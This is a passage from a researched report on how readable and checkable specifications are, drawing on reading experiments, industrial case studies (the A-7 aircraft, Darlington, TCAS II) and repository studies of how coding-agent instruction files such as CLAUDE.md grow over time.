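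The researchers recruited 42 people online who had passed a short SQL exam. After two or three minutes with a tutorial on the diagrams, participants chose the correct English description of each of nine short queries from four deliberately similar options. For example, one option described artists with no album containing a certain kind of track, and another described artists with at least one album containing no such track. Each participant saw three queries as SQL, three as diagrams and three as both.

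| Compared with SQL alone | Time per query | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram alone | 20% less (p < 0.001) | 21% fewer (p = 0.15) |
| Diagram and SQL together | 1% less (p = 0.30) | 17% fewer (p = 0.16) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the diagrams had no effect. So the diagrams almost certainly saved time, but chance could easily explain the smaller number of errors. A pilot study had suggested that the researchers needed 84 participants just to test the effect on time, but they had half that number after excluding 38 people who seemed to have cheated or rushed. People who had both the diagram and the text saved almost no time, perhaps because they read both.

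The SQL already had English keywords, indentation and coloured highlighting, so its wording was not the problem. Readers were faster with the diagrams despite having far more experience with SQL, which is good evidence that a visible structure helps people see what a short query is for.

The diagram experiment is weaker evidence about auditing. Leventidis and colleagues designed the diagrams to help people understand queries, not debug them, and left out how a query treats missing values because they thought this did not affect its intent. In the query about paid invoices, a blank entry in the "paid" column counts as paid, because applying NOT to a missing value gives another missing value, as in the late-fee query. A customer with ten blank entries would be listed as having paid everything. An auditor would want to know this, but a diagram of only the query's intent would not show it.

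### Z and the lines that are not there

The query languages were for people who wanted an answer from a database. Z, a notation from the late 1970s, is for specifying what software must do, and it uses the symbols of logic and set theory. Its main unit is the *schema*, a named box with declarations in the top half and conditions in the bottom half. The late-fee rule could look like this:

```
┌─ ChargeLateFee ─────────────
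│ ΔAccount
│ i? : INVOICE
├─────────────────────────────
│ overdue(i?) > 30
│ i? ∉ onPlan
│ fees′ = fees ⊕ {i? ↦ 1}
└─────────────────────────────
```

The first line brings in another schema, Account, which declares how many days each invoice is overdue, which invoices a payment plan covers and how many fees each invoice carries. The triangle means the operation may change these. The question mark shows that i is an input, and ∉ means "is not in". In the last condition, the small stroke after "fees" marks its value after the operation. The condition requires invoice i to end up with one fee and every other invoice to keep the fees it had. Running the operation every night would therefore still leave invoice i with only one fee.

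The schema has no condition on what happens to payment plans, and Z allows anything the conditions don't exclude. A program that charged the fee and also cancelled every customer's payment plan would satisfy this specification. To prevent that, the writer has to add a line such as onPlan′ = onPlan. Somebody who reads "charge a late fee" in English will assume everything else stays the same, but a reader of Z has to notice that a line is missing.

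In 1999 Kate Finney, Norman Fenton and Alexander Fedorec reported an experiment on how the structure of a Z specification affects readers. Students read equivalent versions of a specification that were divided up differently. They understood it better when it consisted of schemas of about 20 lines than when it was one continuous text, but dividing it into much smaller schemas brought no further benefit. All the versions used the same symbols, so structure can help readers even when the text doesn't resemble English.

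When Colin Snook and Rachel Harrison interviewed people who used formal methods at work, one said that formal specifications were no harder to understand than program code. In 2004 they published an experiment that compared how well people understood a Z specification and a Java program that implemented it, and found little difference. This result counts against the view that mathematical symbols are uniquely hard to read, but only for people who know the notation. Being as readable as Java is also a low standard for a text that customers or managers are supposed to approve.

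### Attempto sentences and what people took them to mean

Controlled English is supposed to let those customers and managers read a specification without learning symbols. *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2009) tested whether untrained people understand Attempto Controlled English, the language in the cash-machine example.

In an earlier test of a similar language, Rabbit, readers had to match each statement to one of four paraphrases in ordinary English. Kuhn pointed out that readers might misunderstand a paraphrase, or might choose the right one because it looked like the statement. He used pictures instead. Each picture showed a small world of people and objects, with arrows for relations such as who sees whom, and readers decided whether sentences about it were true. (The QueryVis experiment also relied on English descriptions, so some of its errors may have come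 from misreading those and not the queries.)

Fifteen people who were not experts in formal knowledge representation judged 40 separate sentences, with five minutes for each group of ten. Kuhn gave them almost no explanation of how to interpret the sentences. They answered correctly 85% of the time, against 50% expected from guessing, and averaged 21 seconds per decision.

The mistakes were concentrated in a few of the 40 sentences, including five that most people got wrong. Readers tended to think, for instance, that "nothing but presents" implies at least one present, but in Attempto's logic such a sentence is also true if there are no presents. In a real specification, someone who wants a program to delete expired invoices might approve the rule "The program deletes nothing but expired invoices", but a program that never deletes anything would also satisfy it.

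This pattern makes the 85% figure less reassuring. When most people misread a sentence in the same way, a second reader will probably agree with the first, whereas that reader would catch most mistakes if they were random. Kuhn thought these mistakes were not specific to Attempto, because people make some of them in other formal languages too. If so, the English wording failed to prevent the misunderstandings but did not cause them.

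That first test did not include a competing language, but Kuhn and Bergel (2013), in *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language*, compared Attempto with other formal languages for describing how a program's parts relate. A typical statement in their system is "Simon maintains every class that belongs to Shapes", where a class is a unit of the program. In an experiment with 20 participants, Attempto was faster and easier to learn and understand. This is fairly direct evidence for English-like wording, but part of the advantage was faster learning, which would matter much less to someone who spends months with the same specification.

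In Kuhn and Bergel's method, English made single statements easier for people to read. Software checked the statements for contradictions with one another and with the program, so the method did not rely on readers to compare them. When Kuhn and Bergel applied it to Mondrian, a program for drawing data, the check helped them find severe flaws in how Mondrian was organised.

### Engineers at Bosch

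When a computer finds a contradiction in a specification, a person still has to understand the report. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch about this problem in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. Of these engineers, 44% found formal notation hard to understand and 34% found it easy, a difference of about four people. The survey did not test how well they read specifications, so those who found the notation easy may have been overconfident.

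The engineers also reported difficulty with *refinement*, which means splitting the specification of a whole system into specifications for its parts. The supplier could have the same difficulty. The specification for its whole billing system might allow at most one late fee per invoice, while the nightly program and the program that prepares monthly statements each have a specification that allows at most one fee from that program. Each specification is easy to read and each program can meet its own, but together the programs can add two late fees to the same invoice.

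A *model checker*, a program that compares a model of a system with its specification, can find this kind of inconsistency. It then produces a counterexample, a sequence of states that ends in a violation. For the supplier, the counterexample would begin with an invoice that has no fee, continue with the nightly run and end with a second fee on the monthly statement. In a real system each state can have many variables, and an engineer has to work out which ones matter.

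Kaleeswaran and colleagues built a tool that explains counterexamples by naming the conflicting components and specifications, stating them in a language closer to English, and highlighting the variables and states involved. Thirteen engineers who already knew formal methods gave their opinions before and after trying it, and most said the explanations helped them understand better and faster than the raw output did.

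The experiment had no separate control group, and people often praise a tool when its developers ask about it. The experiment also changed wording and structure together. Highlighting three relevant variables in a long list would probably help even if the explanation next to it were in symbols, but nobody tested that version.

### From a few lines to hundreds of pages

The findings about structure are more likely to hold for long texts than the findings about English wording. Keywords and controlled English help a reader with each statement, whereas named steps and schemas can reduce the number of statements the reader has to consider together. Finney and her colleagues found that structure helped even without any English, and Welty and Stemple found that it helped on hard queries when the other features of the two languages were held constant.

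But structure that works in a short text creates a new problem in a long one. At 40 lines a page, a 200-page specification has 8,000 lines, or 400 schemas of 20 lines each, which form 79,800 pairs. A reader who understands every schema still has to know which of them change the same data, and the students in Finney's experiment did not have to search a text that large. Leventidis and colleagues proved that their diagrams are unambiguous for queries nested up to three levels deep, which covers the queries they had seen in practice. But a billing system might contain hundreds of such queries, and a diagram of one does not show whether another has changed the figures it uses.

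The tasks were also artificial because readers knew more than an auditor would. Kuhn's readers knew which sentence to judge, and the people in the QueryVis experiment knew that one of four descriptions was correct. An auditor doesn't know whether there is an error, or where it might be.

One student in the experiment by Davulcu and colleagues ended up in a position close to an auditor's after accidentally leaving out one of the task's requirements in standard SQL. The student had written the whole query, had the instructions on the screen and knew from the output that something was wrong, but still had not found the missing requirement when the 80 minutes ran out.

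## Case reports of methods that kept large documents checkable

When a writer forgets a requirement, as that student did, nothing in the prose shows where it should have been. Engineers working on aircraft and a nuclear power station tried layouts that show an omission as an empty box. Their documents ran to hundreds of pages, far longer than anything in the reading experiments. But each report covers a single project and was written usually by someone who had worked on it.

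### Tables for an attack aircraft

In the late 1970s the US Naval Research Laboratory set out to rebuild the flight program of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. The new program had to do exactly what the old one did, but nobody had an up-to-date description of how the old one behaved. According to Heninger (1980), in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems*, none of the existing documents was entirely accurate, and different people gave different answers to the same question. The team could settle some points only by experimenting with the old program.

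The team wrote down its questions before looking for answers. It designed a form for each of the program's 70 inputs and 95 outputs. Whenever a new question came up about one item, the team added it to the form for all of them. For example, after someone asked what value the computer receives while a pilot is turning a switch from one position to the next, the team asked this about every switch.

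Special brackets marked every technical name. Exclamation marks enclosed more than 200 terms defined exactly in a dictionary, so nobody could confuse "!Desig!", a particular sequence of pilot actions, with the ordinary word "designated". Such marking takes little effort and counters the false familiarity that worried Dijkstra. Writing "!answers!" in clause 9 of the supplier's terms might have sent more customers to the definition.

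In an early draft the team described the program's behaviour in prose. It gave this up because specific answers were hard to find and gaps did not show. Suppose the supplier drafts some new rules:

> An invoice that the Customer has not disputed carries a $25 fee only once it is more than 30 days overdue. While a dispute is open, the invoice carries no fee if the Customer has paid the undisputed part. Once the Supplier has answered, the invoice carries no fee for up to 30 days, and a $25 fee from day 30.

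The Navy team's replacement for prose was the *condition table*. Each row covers one situation, each column covers one result, and the boxes contain the conditions for that result:

| Invoice | No fee | $25 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Not disputed | 30 days overdue or less | More than 30 days overdue |
| Dispute open | Customer has paid the undisputed part | |
| Dispute answered | 30 days or less since the answer | 30 days or more since the answer |

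At any time, exactly one condition in the relevant row must be true. The first row passes. The second has a missing case, because neither box covers a customer who has paid nothing. The third has an overlap, because both boxes apply on day 30. In Heninger's logical version of the test, a row's two conditions must always be true when joined with OR and always false when joined with AND. The third row fails because "30 days or less AND 30 days or more" is true on day 30. Writers put an X in a box to show that a result never applies, so a blank box stands out as an oversight.

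Someone who knows nothing about late fees can do this check, and the work grows with the number of rows, not the number of pairs of rows. Another of the team's rules reduced interactions between tables by allowing exactly one function to set each output. The COBOL billing program broke that rule because two distant paragraphs both changed the customer's balance.

But every row could pass even if the supplier had forgotten that customers can return goods. To find omissions, the team also listed assumptions it thought would always hold, such as that the computer would aim at only one target at a time, and showed the list to the people who maintained the old program. They rejected all but four of the assumptions. Heninger observes that reviewers recognise an error much more easily than an omission, and the list turned unspoken assumptions into statements that reviewers could call wrong.

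The finished document replaced several shelves of paper with 500 pages and took about 17 months of one person's work. It also exposed faults, including one where the maintainers had changed one part of the program so that a display came on 22 nautical miles from the target, while another part still used 20 miles. Heninger says that such inconsistencies are conspicuous in the tables, but she does not report a test of how many errors readers found. She was writing for experienced programmers who already knew roughly what the program did.

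### Inspecting the Darlington shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear power station near Toronto has two separate systems for shutting down a reactor in an emergency. One drops rods into the core and the other injects a liquid, both of which absorb neutrons. They were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to run on software, according to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011).

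In 1987 the nuclear regulator hired David Parnas, who had helped to develop the A-7 tables, to advise on whether the software was safe. Parnas thought that the documentation was too poor for anybody to tell, and recommended a redesign. The station's operator, Ontario Hydro, refused because the code had a good record and new code might bring new faults. In 1989 the two sides agreed to inspect the existing code. The inspection had four steps:

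1. One team rewrote the requirements as tables.
2. A second team wrote tables from the code, showing how each routine's outputs depend on its inputs.
3. A third team compared the two sets of tables and investigated each difference to see whether it affected the system's behaviour.
4. The operator and the developer presented the results to the regulator at a meeting with an independent moderator.

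The second step removes intermediate variables, which often make a program hard to follow. A table for the COBOL billing program would omit WORK-AMOUNT and list the four kinds of customer and the change in each one's balance, which is zero in every row. Anyone comparing it with a table of the intended charges would see the fault immediately, without finding the two paragraphs that cause it.

Parnas (1994), in *Inspection of safety-critical software using program-function tables*, argues that inspectors can be confident they have considered every case only if they follow a systematic procedure. Richard Taylor, a reviewer for the regulator, independently wrote many of the proofs and questioned Ontario Hydro when the results differed.

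*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the fullest account of the cost, drawing on interviews with both sides. The inspection took an estimated 35 person-years for about 26,000 lines of code, or roughly three lines per person per working day. It accounted for a quarter of the C$16 million cost of the shutdown computers. Problems with the shutdown software also delayed the station's licence by at least two or three months, and each month of delay cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest.

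In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, who worked on the inspection, puts its cost higher, at more than $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another, but does not say whether these are Canadian dollars. The lower figure seems to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, which is far more labour than 35 person-years. By any of these estimates, even a two-month delay cost more than the inspection.

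The tables were also long. Kelly shows a routine with 34 executable lines and says its tables would fill about 21 pages. Dijkstra's proof of his small program was similarly long relative to the program.

People who took part disagree about what the inspection achieved. According to Parnas, it found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the inspection had uncovered discrepancies, a few of which affected safety and led to changes in the code. Kelly concluded that the money brought "no increase in safety". He complained that the inspectors concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and ignored other risks, such as faults in the compiler. Both accounts could be true, because a fault can be serious in theory and still be unlikely to matter in an emergency.

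It is also hard to know how much the tables themselves helped. Rick Hohendorf, who led the team that wrote tables from the code, said that normally nobody outside the development group examined the code closely and that the tables forced people to do so. Another method that forced people to look closely might also have found the error. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher whom Ontario Hydro hired, took part in a separate analysis that worked backwards from possible accidents. That analysis found no error that could cause an accident, but it led to 42 changes.

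In the interviews, some participants thought that the original informal specification was easier to read for a casual understanding of the system, but that the tables gave a far better real understanding. It took a couple of days to become familiar with the tables' notation and a couple of months to become proficient. An auditor who has only an afternoon may therefore be able to read only the informal version, even though it is worse for finding errors.

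The regulator granted the licence in February 1990, on condition that Ontario Hydro redesign the software. Ontario Hydro could make no changes before the redesign. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the regulator did not think it could judge whether even a small change was safe without repeating the whole inspection. The method had established that one version was acceptable, but it had not made the software easier to check again.

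The redesign was meant to fix this. Engineers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to a single part of the program. They gave constants a permitted range, so a later change within the range needed no new proof. They also split the big comparison in two, checking the design against the requirements and then the code against the design.

The regulator closely examined a "slice" through the documents, which the developers could not predict, rather than reading all of the new material. This works well for detecting widespread carelessness. If one module in ten has a fault that a reader would notice, someone who reads 20 modules at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one. But if only one module out of 400 has such a fault, the chance is 5%. Wassyng and colleagues recommend slices only when the regulator already has confidence in the people and the process. This condition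 is hard to apply to a specification written by an AI model, which can make a mistake in one module even when the other 399 are correct.

### State machines for a collision-avoidance system

TCAS II is a device that warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and recommends a climb or descent to avoid them. Its first specifications, in the 1970s, were in English. By the early 1980s the English had become hard to manage, and manufacturers wanted a stricter specification to build to, so the committee in charge switched to pseudocode, a notation halfway between English and a programming language. That version grew to about 300 pages and went through six revisions. Then Boeing found an error using its simulator, and the committee decided it needed a description people could understand.

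In 1990 an industry and government committee began writing a new English version of the specification, while Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, tried out a formal version as research. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) reports that the committee abandoned the English version and adopted the formal one. Larry Nivert of the Federal Aviation Administration told Craigen and colleagues that people had continually picked apart the agency's English specifications, and that the formal version suited the committee's engineers because it fitted their training.

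The notation describes a system as a *state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them only in specified ways. Each move has a form to fill in. A move for the supplier's invoices could look like this:

```
From:       Unpaid
To:         Unpaid with fee
Trigger:    The nightly billing program runs
Condition:  See the table
Action:     Add $25 to the balance
```

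This move can start only from "Unpaid", so, unlike the COBOL version, it cannot add a second fee the next night.

Leveson's group first wrote the conditions in the symbols of logic. The outside reviewers, including pilots and representatives of airlines and manufacturers, told them to come up with something else. While working on a replacement, the researchers found logical errors in their own symbolic version, although they were used to the notation. They settled on a table like this:

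| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is more than 30 days overdue | T | T |
| A payment plan covers the invoice | F | T |
| The Customer has missed an instalment | – | T |

In the table, T means true, F means false and a dash means that the value doesn't matter. The condition holds if every entry in at least one column matches the facts. The reader can check one column at a time without working out which brackets an "and" or an "or" belongs to.

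Diagrams kept the number of states manageable. Suppose an invoice has three possible states for payment, three for disputes and three for payment plans. That makes 27 combinations, but a diagram that shows the three aspects side by side needs only nine boxes. Leveson's group estimated that TCAS II had at least 10⁴⁰ combinations, and represented them in diagrams with about 100 states on five pages. The full specification was still about 400 pages long in the 1993 version described in the lecture slides *TCAS specification*.

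Contrary to common advice about structure, the group found that hiding detail can make a document harder to understand. Its early drafts hid as much detail as possible at every level so that readers could take in the system in small pieces. But many conditions referred to states that the reader could not see, which made those conditions very difficult to understand. The final version mostly had two levels, an overview and about a page for each component.

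According to Leveson and colleagues, experts on collision avoidance who knew little or nothing about computers read the specification and found errors in it. This is closer to auditing than anything in the SQL experiments, because nobody had planted the errors or told the experts where to look. But the researchers do not say how many errors the experts found or missed. The English version was also never finished, so nobody could compare the two. The reviewers influenced the notation while they were using it, so a newcomer might find it harder. David Lubkowski, who had worked on the pseudocode, still thought the new version was too detailed.

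### Controlled English for mechanics, engineers and testers

Aircraft mechanics around the world work from English manuals, often in their second language. In the 1980s the aerospace industry developed what is now Simplified Technical English for them. Its dictionary permits about 900 general words, usually with one meaning each. For example, "follow" means "come after", so a writer has to tell mechanics to "obey" an instruction. A sentence that gives instructions can have at most 20 words and should normally give only one instruction.

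Two trials in the 1990s tested an earlier version of the language. Shubert and colleagues gave students two aircraft maintenance procedures, with and without the controlled language. It helped students understand the more complex procedure and find information in it, but made little difference to the simpler one. Chervak, Drury and Ouellette tested working mechanics on job cards and found fewer comprehension errors with the controlled version, particularly on difficult cards and among non-native English speakers.

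These studies are better evidence than most case reports because they had comparison groups. However, they concern people who follow one procedure at a time. A mechanic changing a pump, for example, does not need to know whether the pump instructions contradict those for the landing gear.

At Rolls-Royce, Alistair Mavin and colleagues developed EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, while working on the safety rules for jet engine control systems. It consists of five sentence patterns:

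| Kind of requirement | Example for the supplier |
|---|---|
| Always applies | The billing system shall record every payment. |
| After an event | When the Supplier answers a dispute, the billing system shall reset the due date. |
| During a state | While a dispute is open, the billing system shall not add a late fee. |
| If something goes wrong | If an invoice has no due date, then the billing system shall alert a clerk. |
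| With an optional feature | Where the Supplier offers trade discounts, the billing system shall show the discount on the invoice. |

The opening word shows a reader what kind of condition to expect. The fourth pattern also prompts writers to think about what can go wrong. Mavin and colleagues, who developed the patterns, reported in a 2009 paper that rewriting the engine rules in them reduced problems such as vagueness and omission. However, the patterns don't help a reader notice that the second and third requirements leave open what happens to a fee that the supplier charged before the dispute.

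Evaluations of controlled English can be very small. In *RuleCNL*, Feuto Njonko, Cardey and colleagues (2014) collected about 50 business rules from two companies and had four people evaluate a controlled language for expressing them. The language could express 84% of the rules without rewording, and the two business experts said they understood 90% of the results. The researchers did not measure readability separately because they assumed that people read such sentences the same way as ordinary English, an assumption that Kuhn's picture test had already cast doubt on.

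Gherkin, a language for software tests, shows what can happen when such texts multiply. Its designers wanted business staff and programmers to agree on examples of what a program should do:

```
Scenario: Late fee after 30 days
  Given an invoice that is 31 days overdue
  And no payment plan covers the invoice
  When the nightly billing program runs
  Then the balance increases by $25
```

Every line after the title runs code that someone has to write. As with a paragraph name in COBOL, the reader has to trust that the words describe the code. If a colleague later rephrases the second line as "the customer is not on a payment plan", the test suite may end up with two pieces of code for the same idea, which can come to behave differently over time.

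In 2018 Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou published a survey of 75 people who used this approach at work. Respondents valued the shared vocabulary and better communication, but despite the English wording they reported the same maintenance problems that people have with other automated tests. Omissions are also hard for an auditor to spot in a large suite. Each scenario is only an example, so 500 of them can all be correct and still omit the customer who pays nothing during a dispute. That missing case appeared as an empty box in the condition table, but nothing marks its absence in a list of scenarios.

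### Arguments in layers

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommended a layout for mathematical proofs in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). Each step is a numbered claim, and its justification is a list of smaller numbered claims underneath. Readers can stop at whatever depth satisfies them. The argument that a customer owes the fee on the July invoice might look like this, if they had already had one fee that year:

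```
1. The Customer owes a $25 fee on the July invoice.
   1.1 July is unpaid.
       1.1.1 The July payment went to June (clause 8).
       1.1.2 The Customer has made no other payment.
   1.2 July is more than 30 days overdue.
   1.3 No exception applies.
       1.3.1 No payment plan covers July (clause 4).
       1.3.2 The Customer has not disputed July (clause 9).
       1.3.3 This is not the year's first fee (clause 19).
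```

A reader who doubts only the exceptions can go straight to 1.3. If the writer had forgotten the waiver in clause 19, that reader would have a short list to compare with the contract.

Lamport once started to expand a half-page proof from a well-known textbook for his students, and after five pages realised that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later he looked at it again and could see nothing wrong. He began rewriting it in layers and found the error within minutes. This is one person and one proof, and he already suspected an error, but it shows how convincing a faulty argument in ordinary prose can be, even to an expert who has caught it before.

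Writing his proofs in layers helped Lamport because he had to justify every step. Someone who reads only the top layer of another person's argument still has to trust the rest. An AI model could set out its reasoning trace in the same way. A wrong step would probably be easier to find, but the outline might not show how the model reached its answer.

A *safety case* is a layered argument of this kind, which sets out why a system is acceptably safe and what evidence supports each claim. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. Its contractor, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

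The *Nimrod Review* (2009), a government investigation led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. It found that BAE Systems had handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and had not made this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading the reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the exercise as paperwork.

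A better layout would have made the open hazards harder to overlook, and Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand. But layout doesn't help if reviewers don't open the document. The people who bought the safety case expected it to confirm what they already believed, whereas the regulator at Darlington thought the software might be unsafe and could keep the station closed until someone proved it was safe.

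### The UK Tax Law Rewrite

Between the mid-1990s and 2010, a UK government project rewrote most of the country's income tax and corporation tax law in plainer language. It produced seven acts and was supposed to leave the law itself almost unchanged. It is a rare case in which people reworded a very large text while keeping its content nearly the same.

The drafters shortened sentences, put related rules together, added overviews and lists of defined terms, and set out calculations as steps. For example, section 23 of the Income Tax Act 2007 gives seven steps for working out a person's income tax, starting with adding up their taxable income. The old law had no such guide. But several of the steps depend on lists and rules elsewhere in the act, which has more than 1,000 sections, and someone checking the result still has to follow those references.

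The tax authority commissioned the research company Ipsos MORI to interview people who used the new acts. Its 2011 report found that users generally considered the acts clearer, but that tax law remained complex. Some users also had to relearn where everything was. This is what we would expect from Brooks's distinction between essence and accident, because the project was allowed to improve the wording of the rules but had little permission to remove them.

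The interviews measured opinions and don't show whether people made fewer mistakes with the new acts. Experienced tax advisers are also not typical readers.

### Which projects people write about

Craigen and colleagues chose one of their 12 cases, a software project at the British company Praxis, partly because it was complete and had recorded data, which would have ruled out an abandoned project. Successes can also go unreported. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, which describes work at the aerospace company Rockwell Collins, points out that industry has less need than researchers do to publicise its use of these methods. Still, a company with an embarrassing failure has even less reason to publish.

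Praxis specified 37,000 lines of code in 350 pages of Z, with notes in English, and testers and users later found few faults. But the interviewers could not tell whether this was because of the formal specification, the way the programmers had organised the code, or the talent of the people involved.

The successful projects had unusually favourable conditions for checking. Ontario Hydro put up to 30 people on the inspection at a time and let the inspection leader choose from the company's best staff. The TCAS II committee planned another 15 person-years of independent checking after its experts had reviewed the specification. Both groups of reviewers could insist on changes, including changes to the notation. A person who asks an AI model for a specification can also demand changes, but will rarely have the time or the colleagues to work out which changes are needed.

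Many reports also end before anyone knows whether a document stayed checkable. Heninger could say only that the A-7 maintainers planned to keep their document up to date, and Craigen and colleagues wrote about TCAS II before the independent checks had finished. Craigen and colleagues did learn what happened later at Tektronix, an American company that had used Z to design software for its oscilloscopes. Most of the team could read the specification, although they needed English notes for the most complex parts. The developers thought the specification had clarified the design, but the program code had since replaced it as the final description of the system, and the company had not used Z on another project.

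## Repository studies of instruction files for coding agents

Case reports like the one about Tektronix rarely track individual rules after a document is finished. Researchers can do this with the instruction files that developers write for AI coding agents, because developers keep these files in version-control systems such as Git, which store every past version and record who changed the file and when. Researchers can compare successive versions to see when someone added or removed a particular rule.

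A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs its tests. It remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so developers use its instruction file to tell it what it should know. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, reads CLAUDE.md, while several companies' agents read AGENTS.md. If the supplier used an agent to maintain its billing program, the file might contain these lines:

```
- Run the billing tests before every commit.
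- The late-fee code is in billing/fees/.
- Never add a late fee to a disputed invoice.
- Code in billing/fees/ must not use code from billing/reports/.
- Store money as whole cents.
```

Nothing forces a coding agent to obey its instruction file, so the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises developers to use a stricter mechanism, such as a permission rule, for anything the agent must always follow.

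*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects and found that about 26% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder.

### Short files with poor Flesch scores

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of these files and covered 2,303 of them from 1,925 projects.

| Agent | Median length in words | Median Flesch Reading Ease |
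|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 485 | 42.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 535 | 44.4 |
| OpenAI Codex | 335.5 | 51.4 |

These files are short, with the median Claude Code file less than twice as long as the supplier's 20 clauses. The files' Flesch scores, which depend only on word and sentence length, are worse than clause 9's 63 but far better than the merger agreements' average of 3.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues concluded that the files are difficult to read, but their own check gave little support to the readability scores they used. One of them labelled 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores, and the labels had a correlation of only 0.19 with the scores. Files with good scores were mostly lists of short commands, while those with bad scores often had the fullest explanations of how the project fitted together. A developer could therefore improve a file's score by deleting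 the explanation.

Developers' edits to instruction files add more than they remove. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 commits by hand and counted 78 additions of instructions and 19 deletions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorted the headings that developers added and removed into 16 topics, from testing to security, and found more additions than deletions in every topic.

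### Following rules from birth to deletion

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked how long individual instructions last, which counts of added and deleted words can't show. A program split each version of a file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes from 1,867 projects.

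On average, a file grew to contain 226% more instructions than its first version. Outside wholesale rewrites, each commit added a net 4.7 instructions. A few files can greatly raise the average percentage, since a file that goes from two instructions to 40 has grown by 1,900%. Among files that changed, the median growth was only about 19%, and 64% of projects gained instructions while 27% lost some. Chakrabarti's claim that these files "almost never stop growing" is therefore too strong for the typical file.

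At the end of the records, the median file had 39 instructions, and one file in ten had 131 or more. Among 39 instructions there are 741 possible pairs, and among 131 there are 8,515.

Chakrabarti found that 67.2% of instruction removals happened in wholesale rewrites, commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty. In 52 files with a long enough history before and after a rewrite, the median size fell by 73% and then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

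Chakrabarti's explanation is that people need a reason to remove one instruction but not to remove all of them. To delete "Never add a late fee to a disputed invoice", for example, someone has to know whether the agent would start adding such fees again.

### How forgetting makes a file grow

Chakrabarti turned this explanation into a model. Suppose a maintainer deletes a rule only if they can still recover the reason for it and the reason shows that nobody needs the rule any more. The chance that they delete a rule once the file has gone through *a* commits since someone added it is then

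```
h(a) = s × e^(−b × a)
```

where *s* is the chance that the rule is surplus and e^(−*b* × *a*) is the chance that its reason is still recoverable. Chakrabarti estimated *s* at 0.072 and *b* at 0.222 from the histories. With these values, half of all reasons are lost every 3.1 commits. The chance of deletion is 5.8% at the first commit after a rule's arrival, 3.0% at the fourth and 0.8% at the tenth.

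To find the share of rules that nobody ever deletes, multiply the chances of surviving each commit:

```
0.942 × 0.954 × 0.963 × ... = 0.745
```

The factors approach 1 so quickly that the product levels off at 0.745, which means that 74.5% of rules are never removed. A rule that survives its first dozen commits is unlikely to be removed later.

If people add five rules per commit, about 3.7 of them are permanent. After 100 commits the file has about 370 permanent rules, plus a few recent ones that someone will later delete, and it keeps growing at the same rate. If maintainers never forgot the reason for a rule, its chance of deletion would stay at 7.2% per commit. The file would then settle at about 70 rules, because maintainers would delete about five per commit, as many as they add.

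This is close to Naur's account of how programmers lose the theory of a program, but it adds numbers that can be wrong. The figure of 370 applies only to a file that nobody rewrites. It is also a long extrapolation, because the histories had only about 11 commits for each file that changed. A permanent rule may still be useful. With *s* at 7%, the model implies that a rule is usually still worth keeping when a maintainer looks at it.

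Maintainers could in principle test a rule by deleting it, but Chakrabarti points out that the result can mislead them when two rules do the same job, because removing either one does no harm but removing both does. In the worst case, they would have to test every subset of the rules to be certain, and 39 rules have about 550 billion subsets. If no more than two rules ever do the same job, testing 39 single deletions and 741 pairs is enough, which is tedious for a person but feasible for a computer.

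### Other reasons why old rules survive

Chakrabarti tested several rival explanations. If rules mostly went out of date, people should delete old rules more often than new ones, but they delete them less often. Maintainers may also do a fixed amount of tidying, so that any given rule is less likely to be deleted as the file grows. This may explain some of the pattern, but old rules were still less likely to be deleted after Chakrabarti controlled for file size.

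People may also delete the bad rules quickly and keep the good ones, which is harder to rule out. The records show only how often people delete rules of a given age. If most old rules are useful, this rate will fall with age even if everyone remembers why each rule exists. In Chakrabarti's main analysis, a model based on this explanation fitted the data much worse than one based on forgetting. The gap was much smaller in a second analysis that combined the projects differently (0.54 against 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit).

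Chakrabarti also found that people deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's. This is consistent with people remembering why they wrote a rule, but they may also feel freer to delete their own writing.

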